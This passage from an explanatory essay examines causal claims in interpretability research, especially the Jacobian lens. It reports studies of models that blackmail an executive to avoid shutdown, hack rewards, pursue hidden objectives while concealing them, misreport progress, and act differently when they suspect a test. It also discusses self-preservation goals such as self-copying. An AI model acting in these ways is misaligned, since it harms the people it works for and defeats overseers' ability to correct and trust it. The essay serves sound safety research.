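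This conclusion is too strong. Overwriting the weights cuts them off from the earlier layers, as an intervention should, and leaves those layers unchanged. Intermediate variables need to be held fixed only to measure a direct effect, not a total one. So if the answer stays the same when most of the weights are set to zero, that is sound evidence that the weights made little difference to it.

Their doubt is more convincing when the weights are supposed to measure how much each *word* matters. An attention layer multiplies the vector at each position by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose the earlier layers have already mixed the information from two words, so that both positions hold the value 4. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 then give the same output, 4, as weights of 0.1 and 0.9. Yet replacing either word might change both values, and so change the output. The experiments changed the weights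 exactly, but the weights were a poor measure of how much the words mattered.

Grimsley and colleagues also draw on Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply to the original experiments. Wiegreffe and Pinter found that some of the tasks were so easy that a classifier did just as well with equal attention weights everywhere. They also objected that the experiments had combined new weights with old layers, a combination that training would not produce. On tasks where attention helped, they therefore required the alternative weights to come from a model trained as a whole, and the weights could then vary much less without changing the output.

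### Which variable an explanation should name

Even a perfectly surgical intervention leaves a choice about how to describe what it changed. Franklin-Hall argues that interventionism has no good way to make this choice. Her main example is a pigeon trained to peck at red targets. It sees a scarlet target and pecks. An explanation could cite any of these contrasts:

- The target was scarlet rather than cyan.
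- The target was red rather than some other color.
- The pigeon saw red, or got food, or was tickled, or received electrical stimulation of its cerebellum, rather than none of these.

In each case, an intervention that replaced the actual condition with its alternative would have prevented the peck. Most people think "red" gives the best explanation, and Woodward tried to show why. He proposed that a cause should be proportional to its effect, meaning roughly that each difference in the cause should go with a difference in the effect. But as Franklin-Hall points out, "scarlet or cyan" matches "peck or no peck" as well as "red or not red" does.

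Interventionists could add that a good variable should cover all the ways the effect might come about. This rules out "scarlet or cyan", but it also favors the long list over "red". They could then require the relationship to be stable, meaning that it depends on few background conditions. The long list does worse here, because the red target works only in adequate light and the smell of food may need moving air. Franklin-Hall replies that someone could build these conditions into the variable, with alternatives such as "red in adequate light" or "food in moving air". The resulting variable meets every standard perfectly but explains almost nothing about why this pigeon pecked. She compares it to the explanation Molière mocked, that opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

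Work with gradients can produce explanations of the same kind. By definition, the gradient of a threatening word's score is the direction in which a small change raises that score fastest. Suppose a researcher calls this direction "the intention to threaten" and then tests whether moving along it makes threats more likely. A small enough move is bound to raise the score, so the label only restates the effect used to find the direction.

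Franklin-Hall mentions two possible restrictions on variables. One is to allow only properties that are "natural" in some metaphysical sense, but she is wary of this because philosophers might just copy the variables scientists already use. The other is to prefer variables that people can currently manipulate. This may help explain why we attribute people's behavior to their beliefs rather than their neurons, but it is little help with a neural network, where a researcher can manipulate any direction.

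Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, argues that interventionism needs no such restriction. On this view, the purpose of an explanation is to identify interventions that would have changed the outcome. Changing the target to green and doing nothing else would have prevented the peck. The explanation that cites red includes this fact, but the long list leaves it out despite covering more possibilities, because an intervention on the list has to control the food, the tickling and the stimulation as well as the color. "Red" includes everything that "scarlet rather than cyan" does and adds the other colors. An interventionist can therefore prefer red to scarlet without having to prefer the long list to red.

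The same reasoning applies to the blackmail experiment, where researchers deleted the directions for about thirty words together. The result doesn't show what deleting only the direction for "fictional" would have done, so an explanation based on one concept from the group needs a more specific experiment.

Woodward (2018) answered Franklin-Hall by revising his account of proportionality and introducing the idea of conditional irrelevance. Details are conditionally irrelevant if, once the value of a higher-level variable is fixed, changing them makes no further difference to the effect. Once the target is red, for instance, its exact shade doesn't matter. This suggests a way to test a label for a variable inside a network. If "threat of shutdown" is the right variable, changing the wording of the threat, or anything else about how the model represents it, should not change the decision as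 long as the threat remains.

### Causal abstraction

These replies help researchers choose among variables whose meaning is already known, such as colors, but researchers first have to establish what a vector inside a network stands for. To do this, Geiger and colleagues write down a simple algorithm whose variables people understand and test whether parts of the network play the roles of those variables. If the network responds to interventions as the algorithm does, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

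Geiger and colleagues' worked example is a task with four shapes, each a triangle, square or pentagon. The answer is "true" if the first two shapes match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. An obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables, "first pair matches" and "second pair matches", and answers "true" when they have the same value. Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand to do the task, with four neurons meant to play the role of each variable.

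They test it with interchange interventions, a form of patching in which the algorithm predicts the result in advance:

1. Take a base input: pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square. The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is "false".
2. Take a source input: square, pentagon, triangle, triangle. Here the second pair matches.
3. In the algorithm, run the base input but give "second pair matches" its value from the source. Both variables are now true, so the answer becomes "true".
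4. In the network, run the base input but give the four corresponding neurons their values from the source, and check whether the answer also becomes "true".

There are 81 possible inputs, which give 6,561 combinations of base and source for each variable, and 531,441 ways to swap both variables using two sources. The network's output matched the algorithm's every time. For networks that match only sometimes, researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of swaps on which the outputs match.

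The baseline for this score is about 56 percent, which is what four neurons with no effect on the output would score. Swapping their values would never change the network's answer, and the algorithm's answer also stays the same whenever the swapped variable has the same value in the base and the source. With randomly chosen shapes, a pair matches one time in three, so the two values agree with probability 1/9 + 4/9 = 5/9.

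More than one description of the neurons can get a perfect score. The four neurons might hold a measure of how different the two shapes are, which the next layer treats as "no match" whenever it isn't zero. An algorithm with a "difference" variable would then pass the test as well as one with a "match" variable. The inputs also limit what the test can show. If every dangerous email in an experiment threatens to shut the model down, a variable for any danger would pass as a variable for the threat of shutdown. The researcher needs emails with other dangers to distinguish the two variables.

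In trained networks, a variable is often spread over many neurons that also carry other information. Geiger and colleagues therefore train a rotation of the activation space so that its new axes line up with the algorithm's variables as closely as possible. In one test, they found a rotation under which a trained network matched the shape-matching algorithm, although the algorithm was not apparent from the network's weights. But Lin and Liu (2026) caution in *Position* that, because the search tries to maximize agreement, a high score may reflect a match that the search created rather than one that the network normally uses.

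A two-number activation (a, b) shows how this could happen. Suppose a is 2 when a text threatens shutdown and 0 otherwise, but the later layers don't use it. The output equals b, which is 0 for every real text. The researcher patches along the direction (1, 1) from a text with a threat, where the activation is (2, 0), into a text without one, where it is (0, 0). Patching along a direction copies only the component in that direction, so the activation becomes (1, 1), which has the same component along (1, 1) as (2, 0) does. The output rises from 0 to 1. The direction seems to carry information about the threat to the output, but no such information reaches the output in an ordinary run. Lin and Liu describe a related result by Makelov and colleagues. Patching a direction that seemed to represent a feature had the expected effect, but so did activating another direction at right angles to it.

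Geiger and colleagues reduce this risk by interpreting an activation only if some real input produces it. In their shape-matching network, the values copied into the four neurons always meet this condition. In the two-number example, both texts are real, but no text produces the patched activation (1, 1).

### Derivatives that point away from real activations

The same problem affects derivatives more directly. In the two-number example, the derivative of the output is 0 with respect to a and 1 with respect to b, so the gradient points towards activations that no real text produces. The activation manifold, the set of activations that the model produces, usually occupies a small part of the space of possible vectors. A gradient measures the output's sensitivity to changes in every direction in that space, including those that lead off the manifold.

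*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) gives a simple case with inputs instead of activations. A model forecasts the next value in a series from the two values before it, $x_1$ and $x_2$. In the data, $x_2$ is always a fixed multiple of $x_1$. If the multiple is one half, two possible models are

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_2, \qquad g(x_1, x_2) = x_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(x_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}x_1\right)$$

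The term in brackets is zero for all real data, so f and g give the same forecast on that data. Both give 2 for the input (4, 2), but the gradient of f is (0, 1) and the gradient of g is (−0.25, 1.5). If both inputs change together as they do in the data, from (4, 2) to (6, 3), both forecasts rise to 3. If $x_1$ alone changes to 6, f stays at 2 and g falls to 1.5, but (6, 2) never occurs in the data.

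The paper tested four gradient methods, including integrated gradients, on a pair of functions of this form. All four gave $x_1$ a score of zero for the first function and a score of 0.20 or 0.25 for the second. The paper counts this as an error because it requires any two models that agree on all real data to receive the same scores.

Whether the gradients are wrong depends on the question. Intervening on $x_1$ alone changes g but not f, so by Woodward's minimal condition the gradients are correct for both models. But they mislead someone who wants to know how the models differ on the data they will actually receive, because the models don't differ on that data.

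The paper's requirement can also prevent scores from showing which input a model uses. The function $\tfrac{1}{2}x_1$ agrees with f on all real data too, so both functions must get the same scores, although $\tfrac{1}{2}x_1$ uses only $x_1$ and f uses only $x_2$. The paper further requires that an input score zero if it adds no information about the output once the other inputs are known. Here each input determines the other, so both would have to score zero, even though the forecast depends on the data.

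Averaging over many inputs doesn't remove the difficulty. *How to Track Your Tangent Space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026) studies the averaged Jacobians that the Jacobian lens uses. At each point on the activation manifold, it splits the Jacobian into a tangent part, for directions along the manifold, and a normal part, for directions at right angles to it. The tangent part describes how the output changes from one real activation to nearby ones, so the network's behavior on the manifold determines it. The normal part depends on what the network would do with activations that it never produces.

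Mackey and colleagues proved that a network's behavior on its activation manifold does not, in general, determine its full averaged Jacobian. Two smooth functions can give the same outputs for every activation on the manifold and still have different averaged Jacobians. The theorem concerns mathematically possible functions. The researchers stress that in a trained network, the part of the Jacobian normal to the manifold is not arbitrary, because training and the network's limited capacity constrain it.

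Mackey and colleagues discarded the normal part and averaged only the tangent part in three open language models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. This made the lens substantially worse at finding the expected words. Much of the useful signal was in the normal part. The tangent parts were about as large as expected on individual texts, but in the middle and later layers they increasingly canceled when averaged. The tangent directions in a large model can only be estimated, so a better estimate might recover some of the loss.

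Despite this loss, the meaning of the activations may still lie on the manifold. Mackey and colleagues also tried keeping the full averaged Jacobian and projecting each activation onto its tangent directions instead. For Qwen 2.5, the lens then worked as well as before or better on all six sets of tests. Results for the other two models varied more from task to task, particularly on arithmetic.

So the normal part of an averaged Jacobian can be informative, but a model's ordinary behavior can't confirm this. If such a Jacobian suggests that a direction represents the threat of shutdown, a researcher can test this by swapping the activation's component along that direction between real texts with and without the threat, and seeing whether the resulting activations resemble ones that real texts produce.

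### Disclosing the assumptions

These checks are possible only if researchers know which assumptions a causal claim depends on. Lin and Liu propose that papers on the inner workings of models state them. They borrow the idea from economics, where researchers who claim a causal effect usually explain why their data can distinguish it from a mere correlation. They would require papers to:

1. say in the abstract whether the main claim is causal or only about an association;
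2. name the strategy that supports a causal claim, such as activation patching;
3. list the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons for believing them;
4. test each core assumption, show how the results would change without it, or say what finding would count against it;
5. discuss what would remain of the conclusions if the main assumptions failed.

For example, a paper claiming that a "threat of shutdown" direction causes blackmail would have to state the assumption that the direction doesn't also represent urgency or danger in general. The paper could test this with urgent emails that threaten nobody and with emails that threaten someone other than the model.

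Lin and Liu audited ten papers, chosen to cover several kinds of research. None had a section on such assumptions, though six discussed some of them. None tested whether an assumption was false, and three partly examined how much their results depended on one. Five papers used a good score on a measure such as faithfulness or alignment in place of an argument that the proposed cause was the real one, and three more did this in part. The other two kept the score and the argument separate, and both were about how such measures can fail.

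The audit had only one coder, and Lin and Liu don't present the ten papers as a representative sample. In a follow-up on 30 papers, two coders again recorded no dedicated section. But they worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could easily have missed one in the body of a paper. Between 19 and 26 of the 30 papers used a good score in place of stated assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the coders' disagreements.

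## The Jacobian lens: averaged sensitivities read as signs of intention

With most methods, a researcher finds a direction and then decides what to call it. The Jacobian lens computes one direction for each token in the model's vocabulary, so every direction comes with a label. These labels need as much evidence as any others, even though they make the output easy to read as a list of the model's thoughts. An accurate list of thoughts would not by itself show that the model intends anything.

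### From a thousand Jacobians to a list of words

A language model keeps a vector for each position in the text, and each layer in turn adds to it. After the last layer, a fixed matrix converts the vector into the token scores. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the Anthropic researchers build the lens for one middle layer in three steps and then use it in a fourth:

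1. They run the model on a text of 128 tokens and store the layer's vector at every position.
2. They compute the Jacobian from each of these vectors to the vectors near the end of the network, at the same position and at every later one. It describes how a tiny change in the middle would alter what the model is disposed to say there and further on.
3. They average these Jacobians over positions and over a thousand texts that resemble the model's training data. This leaves one matrix for the layer.
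4. To read an activation from a new prompt, they multiply it by this matrix, convert the result to token scores with the model's own final step, and sort the tokens by score.

In symbols,

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

where $h_{\ell,t}$ is the vector at layer ℓ and position t, and $W_U$ is the matrix that produces the token scores. The norm function rescales the vector, and softmax turns scores into probabilities.

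Suppose a layer has only two activations, p and q, and the vocabulary has only two words, "threat" and "recipe". The derivative of the score for "threat" with respect to p is 3 in one text and −1 in a second, so its average is 1. The derivative of the score for "recipe" with respect to q is 0.5 in both texts, and all other derivatives are zero. If a new prompt produces p = 2 and q = 1, the lens gives "threat" a score of 2 and "recipe" a score of 0.5, leaving out the rescaling, so it ranks "threat" first. But if the derivatives for the new prompt are the same as in the second text, raising p would make "threat" less likely.

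So a word can top the list even if changing the activation wouldn't change that word's score on the prompt under study. If the average derivative is nonzero, the derivative must be nonzero in at least one of the thousand texts, which is enough for the minimal causal claim, but only for that text. The readout also multiplies the average derivative by the whole activation. This gives a first-order estimate of the effect of changing the activation from zero to its full value, a far larger change than a derivative describes.

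The researchers accept this loss of detail about the single prompt because they want to find the model's general disposition to voice a concept. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache developed the theory of consciousness that inspired the paper. They and their colleagues call averaging "the conceptual heart of the method" in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

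### What survives the averaging

Averaging Jacobians over a thousand texts that differ in subject and style bases a claim on a wider range of circumstances, but each Jacobian still describes only the effect of a tiny intervention. The average also doesn't show whether the effect is stable across texts. A derivative of 1 in every text has the same average as a derivative of 10 in a hundred texts and 0 in the other nine hundred.

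An October 2026 analysis works out which directions do well under this procedure. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, point out that an average Jacobian need not resemble any of the Jacobians that went into it, and they show differences of this kind in four open language models. They then split the lens's response to a direction v into three factors:

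$$\lVert J v \rVert = a(v)\;\rho_\tau(v)\;\rho_c(v)$$

The magnitude a is the average size of the effect that a small change along v has on the final layer. The lag coherence $\rho_\tau$ is close to 1 if the effect is the same across later tokens, and the context coherence $\rho_c$ is close to 1 if the effect is the same across texts.

For example, suppose a small change along v alters some output by 4 and 2 at two later positions in one text, and by −3 and 1 in another. The average size of these four effects is 2.5. The effects average 3 in the first text and −1 in the second. The average size of those two numbers is 2, so the lag coherence is 2/2.5 = 0.8. The average over both texts is 1, so the context coherence is 1/2 = 0.5. The lens records the product, 2.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 1, as the response. A direction with a constant effect of 1 would get the same response.

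Ostrow and colleagues tested the theory on the four open models, where the leading lens directions scored higher than random directions on all three factors. They also trained small transformers to track three hidden quantities that persisted from step to step with probabilities of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95. In every training run, the lens ranked the quantities in order of persistence, as the theory predicted. The tests on the open models used one set of texts and one layer per model, and they ranked general directions, not the word directions that the Anthropic researchers use.

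The theory matters for claims about intentions because its example of a feature with high lag coherence is the overall topic of a document. The lens should easily find a topic that persists for many tokens. A lasting goal might be just as steady, so the theory doesn't distinguish a goal from a topic. But the effects of a conditional plan, such as threatening someone only when there is leverage and cooperating otherwise, could differ so much between texts that they largely cancel in the average.

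### Larger interventions along lens directions

The Anthropic researchers supplemented derivatives with direct interventions on the model's activations. In one experiment they asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. The lens listed "Soccer" just before the model answered "Soccer". When they replaced the activation's component along the "Soccer" direction with an equal one along the "Rugby" direction, the model answered "Rugby". Across fourteen categories, such swaps moved the new word into the model's top five answers in 88 percent of trials. These interventions are finite, so they extend the claim beyond the tiny changes that derivatives describe.

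A stronger result comes from the arithmetic problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. As the model worked towards 49, the lens listed the intermediate values 21 and 42 at successive layers. Replacing 42 with 63 changed the model's top answer to 70, which is 63 + 7. Replacing 21 with 63 changed it to 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. If the direction for 63 merely pushed the model to say "63", it would not have produced either answer. The effect of 63 depended on which step it replaced, which is good evidence that the directions carry the values they are labeled with.

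The evidence is weaker for other models. Anthropic invited a review from Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research on language models at Google DeepMind. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), Nanda reports reproducing several of the findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, but the arithmetic and poetry experiments failed. Nanda thinks experimental error or the model's weaker abilities could explain the failures.

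Even a correctly labeled direction may control only part of what a model does with a piece of information. Dehaene and colleagues describe an experiment in which the Anthropic researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" while the model read a Spanish passage. When asked to name the language, the model said French, and when asked for the word for "hello" in that language, it said "Bonjour". But when it only had to continue the passage, it kept writing in Spanish. The swap changed what the model reported about the language but not which language it used. Similarly, a direction labeled "shutdown" might determine what a model says about being shut down without determining what the model does about it.

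### The blackmail scenario

In the blackmail scenario, the lens listed words about coercion even before the shutdown announcement, where it listed "threat" and "survival". On the emails about the affair, the list included "leverage", "scandal" and "black", the first token of "blackmail". At the last position before the model's turn, it included "leverage", "threatening", "assassination", "murder" and "solution".

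The words are reasonable evidence that the model had registered coercion as a possibility, which is roughly what the researchers mean by its "consideration of coercion", but they don't show that it intended to coerce anyone. Someone who reads a thriller in which a clerk finds compromising emails will think of blackmail without intending any. The last list contains "murder" as well as "threatening", and nobody concludes from it that the model meant to have the executive killed. The unmodified model also never attempted blackmail.

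The intervention targeted a different set of words. The researchers deleted about thirty directions belonging to tokens that suggest artificiality and that had ranked in the lens's top 20 somewhere in six versions of the scenario. Deleting them from the middle layers at every position reduced how often the model stated in its reasoning that the scenario was a test, from 71 percent of runs to 3 percent. The model attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180 modified runs and in none of the 180 unmodified ones. If the deletion had made no difference and the runs were independent, the chance that all 13 attempts would fall among the modified runs is about 1 in 10,000.

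This shows that something the deleted directions carry, or lead the model to write, makes the model less likely to blackmail, but it is harder to say what that something is. Nanda suggests a "boring hypothesis" that the deletion may simply make the model less likely to write certain words. The model reasons in writing before it acts, so if it can't easily write "this is a test", its later reasoning will be different even if its silent recognition of the test is unchanged. Banning the words from the output without changing the activations might also greatly reduce stated awareness of the test.

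Nanda still expects some real effect beyond this, because the unmodified model never attempted blackmail, even in the roughly 52 of its 180 runs where it didn't mention a test. If the true rate of blackmail in those runs had been 7.2 percent, the modified model's rate, the chance of seeing no attempts would be about 2 percent. This counts against the boring hypothesis but doesn't refute it, since the 52 runs may differ in other ways. In some of them, for instance, the model may have declined so quickly that it had no occasion to mention a test.

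The label "test-awareness" is also uncertain. In another experiment, the researchers instructed the model to play one of 40 characters, from a demon to a poet. The words "disclaimer" and "fictional" frequently ranked near the top of the lens at the start of the model's turn, though no test was involved. Deleting "fictional" in the blackmail scenario might therefore weaken the model's representation of playing a part as well as its representation of a possible test. Lens directions also only approximate the model's own, as Nanda notes, so deleting them removes only a fraction of a concept.

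The researchers conclude that the deletion exposed a hidden "misaligned propensity", which is a claim about how the model would behave if it believed the scenario was real. The deletion tests that claim only to the extent that it removes the model's doubts about the scenario and nothing else. The researchers also stress that the modified model still declined to use blackmail in the large majority of runs, often on the grounds that blackmail is wrong regardless of its own situation.

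In another experiment, they trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write reflections on ethical principles when someone interrupted a task to ask for them. They then tested it, without any interruption, on transcripts in which an agent had invented a software bug and now had to report its progress. The training lowered a dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07. Deleting the directions for 176 words about ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the untrained model's at 0.25, so the deletion removed something that the training had added. On a second benchmark, the deletion raised the trained model's score from 0.05 to 0.23, but it also raised the untrained model's from 0.38 to 0.48, so only part of the trained model's increase can count as undoing the training.

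### Two models with planted flaws

The paper describes the lens as uncovering "internal signatures of their intentions" in two model organisms, which are models where the researchers know in advance what there is to find.

MacDiarmid and colleagues trained the first model to engage in reward hacking, which means earning credit in training without doing the task properly. They first trained it on synthetic documents that described ways to cheat on coding tasks, then used reinforcement learning in coding environments, where it learned to cheat, and finally gave it safety training, which removed only some of its misbehavior. The Anthropic researchers used 40 ordinary coding prompts to compare the model after each stage with a baseline that had gone through none of them. Half the prompts asked for a function for the user's own system, and half showed a test that the code had to pass. For each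 prompt, the researchers counted how often words such as "fake", "trick", "fraud" and "secretly" appeared in the lens's top ten across the middle layers.

One prompt asked for a function to check credit card numbers. The researchers made the reply begin with "I" and read the lens there. The baseline's list contained "code", "request" and "prompt", while the other three versions had "fake", "secretly", "fraud" and "trick". The pattern held across the 40 prompts, with almost no such words for the baseline. The signal was weaker when the researchers averaged over the first 20 tokens the model wrote itself, and there was no signal on prompts that didn't involve code.

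These readouts show that training changed which words the model is primed to produce when it starts to write code. The researchers go further and describe "a representation of deceptive intent". But the deception words were already common after the first stage, when the model had been trained on documents about cheating and no reward had yet reinforced any. Training on many such documents could well lead a model to associate code with cheating, whether or not it is disposed to cheat. The signal then grew with the coding stage and shrank with safety training, which fits a disposition to cheat, but practice at cheating would also strengthen the association. The researchers only read the activations in this case and did not intervene on them, so the results can't separate the two explanations. It would help to compare this model with one trained on as many documents that condemn cheating, with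 no training to cheat.

The second model organism, from Marks and colleagues, has a hidden objective. They trained it to believe that the systems scoring its answers have fixed biases, such as favoring recipes with chocolate, and to satisfy these biases while hiding that it does so. The Anthropic researchers read the lens at the start of the model's replies to three kinds of prompt: neutral questions such as "What is 17 times 23?", prompts related to a bias, such as a request for a banana bread recipe, and questions about the model itself. They looked for "reward" and "bias" in the top 25. Both words appeared consistently for all three kinds of prompt, most often when a bias was relevant, and never for the baseline model. Neither word appeared with the logit lens, which leaves out the Jacobian.

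The topic of the model's training can explain this result, even though 17 times 23 has nothing to do with reward or bias. Nanda warns that training a model organism may leave it always thinking about the narrow subject of that training. The appearance of "reward" in an arithmetic problem fits this explanation at least as well as a standing objective, because the biases give the model nothing to do there. The higher counts on prompts that touched on a bias suggest that relevance also matters. But the two words don't show what the model does with the biases, since a model trained to notice and resist them might produce the same list. The researchers again read the activations without changing them, so the readout can't show that the "reward" direction leads the model to add chocolate to banana bread.

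### Topics, options and intentions

Other results in the paper confirm that a word's presence in the lens can't show whether the model is pursuing something, is avoiding it or has only just read about it. The researchers had a model copy a sentence unrelated to a given concept. The concept almost never appeared in the lens when they gave no instruction about it. It appeared more often when they told the model to ignore it, and more often still when they told the model to concentrate on it. Merely mentioning the concept could make it appear almost as strongly as the instruction to concentrate did.

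The lens doesn't show everything the model represents, though. In one experiment, a passage led up to an adjective. When the model was asked for the next word, it supplied an adjective, but "adjective" didn't appear in the lens. When it was asked for that word's part of speech instead, "adjective" appeared in the lens at three positions in the same passage. So "leverage" appearing in the lens over the affair emails suggests that the model was treating the affair as leverage in some way it could put into words, which goes beyond representing a topic but falls short of an intention to use the leverage.

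Experts interpret these results differently. Dehaene and colleagues see "otherwise invisible signs of deception and malicious intent" in the deliberately misaligned models, and clear evidence of covert deliberation. Nanda is convinced that models have a working memory for intermediate results and that the lens gives partial access to it. But he considers the lens more useful for generating hypotheses than for validating them. He expects many false positives and would like data on how often they occur.

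The best example of a useful hypothesis comes from an audit of Claude Opus 4.5. When the model searched for recent interpretability research, the auditor returned invented results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model's reply ignored them and instead described progress that it had invented. The lens listed "fake", "injection", "fraud" and "poison" over the search results, which suggests that the model took the results for a prompt injection, text planted to manipulate it. Nanda hadn't thought of this explanation on first reading the case. An investigator could then test it, for instance by making the results more believable and seeing whether the model reports them.

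Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia ran such a test on Qwen. They noticed that Chinese tokens for "what does it mean" appeared in the lens after ambiguous sentences, such as puns and lines of verse without context. They guessed that the tokens reflect an attempt to work out what kind of text it is. When they steered against the directions for these tokens, the model more often missed the pun or stopped rhyming. But deleting the directions had little effect, and steering can disrupt a model in other ways, so they call the finding preliminary.

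The Anthropic researchers themselves note several limits. The lens can name only single-token concepts, and they can't make sense of some of its lists. It also treats the activation as an unordered collection of concepts. A list with "threat", "self" and "shutdown" doesn't show who is threatening whom, and a motive consists largely of such relations. Well-practiced behavior can bypass the lens, as the Spanish passage showed, so a readout with no warning signs doesn't rule out a harmful habit. They recommend using the lens to flag transcripts for review but don't claim that it is sufficient for monitoring a model's alignment.

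An automated investigator also used the lens to judge 18 claims about what Claude Opus 4.6 was thinking in six transcripts. On four of them, it did about as well as an investigator that used natural-language autoencoders, a method that takes more compute and describes activations in sentences. It did worse on the other two. For one of these, it had to judge whether the model recognized that its answer served a hidden goal. The lens gave "reward", "contestant" and "rejection", which the investigator reasonably called far from conclusive. The answers counted as correct came from the autoencoder method, so the test measures agreement between the two tools more than accuracy.

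### Testing the lens against a known label

Silent awareness of being evaluated is simpler than an intention, so the lens should have a better chance of detecting it. The Anthropic researchers built a score from the lens's log-probabilities for "fictional" and "simulation", minus the average for a hundred unrelated words. When they rewrote test prompts to look like real use, the score fell on all eleven sets of prompts. They also compared the score with labels from natural-language autoencoders on transcripts of Claude Opus 4.6. The AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, was 0.853, where 0.5 is chance. But this too is agreement between two readouts, which could both be wrong in the same way.

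In November 2026, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues tested the lens against a model's behavior in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. They trained the open model Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 synthetic documents about a fictional family of models that add a section sign (§) to their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They then trained it to keep its written reasoning largely free of remarks about tests or the sign. This let them label each prompt by whether the model's answer contained the sign.

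The label changes as it should when the model is told whether it is being evaluated. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, telling the model that it was being evaluated raised the rate of the sign from 5 to 94 percent, and telling it that it was not lowered the rate to zero. Donnelly and colleagues then tested whether activations from just before the model began to reason could predict the sign. They built every method from the original model, so none had information about what the sign meant. The table gives the AUC for Anthropic's score, for a version that compares longer lists of words about evaluation and about real use, and for the best of ten linear probes, which are simple classifiers of activations.

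| Prompts | Anthropic's lens score | Extended lens score | Best probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real conversations) | 0.676 | 0.821 | 0.794 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.542 | 0.777 | 0.850 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.519 | 0.657 | 0.512 |
| Triggers | 0.446 | 0.516 | 0.527 |
| Median | 0.531 | 0.717 | 0.661 |

Anthropic's two words did barely better than chance. The longer lists did better, so some of the failure is due to the choice of words rather than the lens. But 0.717 came from the best of 22 lens readouts at the best of 11 positions, so a fresh test would probably give a lower figure. On BBH, whether a prompt began with "Answer" or "Make" predicted the sign with an AUC of 0.973, so a readout could do well there by picking up the format of the question.

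A direction can strongly affect a behavior without predicting when it will occur. Adding one of the probe directions to the activations raised the rate of the sign on HarmBench from 5 to 41 percent, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 0.2 percent. Yet as a predictor of the sign, the same direction had a median AUC of 0.485, which is no better than chance.

The label is also limited because the sign follows cues that a prompt is a test question, such as a multiple-choice format, rather than suspicions about why someone is asking. Some awareness may also arise only during the reasoning, after the point where the lens scores in the table were taken. On Agentic Misalignment, a benchmark of workplace scenarios like the blackmail one, the model produced the sign in only 0.2 percent of runs, and in 0.4 percent when told outright that it was being evaluated. The study therefore can't settle whether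 "fake" and "fictional" indicated test-awareness in the blackmail scenario.

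## What a goal claim says about behavior under intervention

Suppose the Jacobian lens correctly showed that a model was representing a threat of shutdown and a suspicion that it was being tested. Those would be facts about the model on one prompt, whereas the claim that it has the goal of staying in operation is also about what it would do on other prompts, including many that nobody will ever write. A goal is therefore a disposition, like fragility, and may not show when someone tests for it.

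### Dispositions that don't show

A glass wrapped in thick packing is still fragile even though it would survive a blow, so fragility can't be defined simply as breaking when struck. Philosophers say that the packing masks the glass's disposition to break.

The philosopher C. B. Martin described another kind of case, which philosophers call a fink. When a wire is live, current flows into any conductor that touches it. Martin imagined a dead wire with a device attached that detects an approaching conductor and instantly makes the wire live. Touching this wire would produce a current, even though the wire is dead until a conductor approaches. A device that works in reverse cuts the power to a live wire whenever a conductor approaches, so nobody can find out by touching the wire that it was live.

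Language models can present the same difficulties. An instruction never to make threats could mask a disposition to make them. A safeguard that sends any conversation about shutdown to a different model works like the reversed device, because the original model never responds. Steering and ablation could work like Martin's original device, by giving the model a tendency it lacked until the researcher changed its activations.

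Masks also affect derivatives. Let t be the strength of a shutdown threat in the prompt, s the strength of the model's suspicion that it is in a test, from 0 to 1, and y its tendency to make a threat of its own:

$$y = (1 - s)\,\max(0,\; t - 1)$$

At t = 0.5 and s = 0, both derivatives are zero because the threat is too weak to have any effect. Raising t to 3 gives y = 2. At t = 3 and s = 1, suspicion masks the disposition completely, so the derivative with respect to t is zero and no change to t alone would affect y. The derivative with respect to s is −2, so a local measurement reveals the mask. But at t = 0.5 and s = 1, both derivatives are zero, and y stays at zero unless a researcher changes both variables.

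Now suppose that any threat strong enough to matter also looks staged, so that every prompt with t above 1 sets s to 1. Then no prompt will make this model threaten anyone, but overwriting s with 0 at t = 3 would. Deleting directions for words such as "fake" in the blackmail scenario was an attempt at this kind of intervention. The result calls for caution because, as with Martin's original device, an intervention that brings out a behavior may also have created the disposition to it.

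Many dispositions also show up in more than one way. In *The Concept of Mind*, Gilbert Ryle pointed out that a hard object resists deformation, but also makes a sharp sound when struck and hurts anyone who bumps into it. A model with the goal of staying in operation might threaten an executive, plead with one, or copy itself to another computer. If it saw no risk of shutdown, it might just do its work. The derivative of a threatening word's score concerns only the threats. The model could still have the goal when this derivative is zero, and a large derivative could mean that the model is disposed to make threats for some other reason.

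### Low sensitivity as evidence of control

The different expressions of a goal tend to produce the same outcome. If a system brings about the same outcome as circumstances change, its actions will depend heavily on those circumstances and the outcome will depend on them very little.

A room with a heating and cooling system shows this pattern. Let D be the temperature the room would have without the system, A the number of degrees the system adds, O the actual temperature and r the target on the dial:

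$$O = D + A, \qquad A = -G\,(O - r)$$

The system heats the room when it is colder than the target and cools it when it is warmer. The gain, G, determines how strongly it reacts. Since O depends on A and A depends on O, the causal graph contains a loop, and the equations describe the values at which the system settles:

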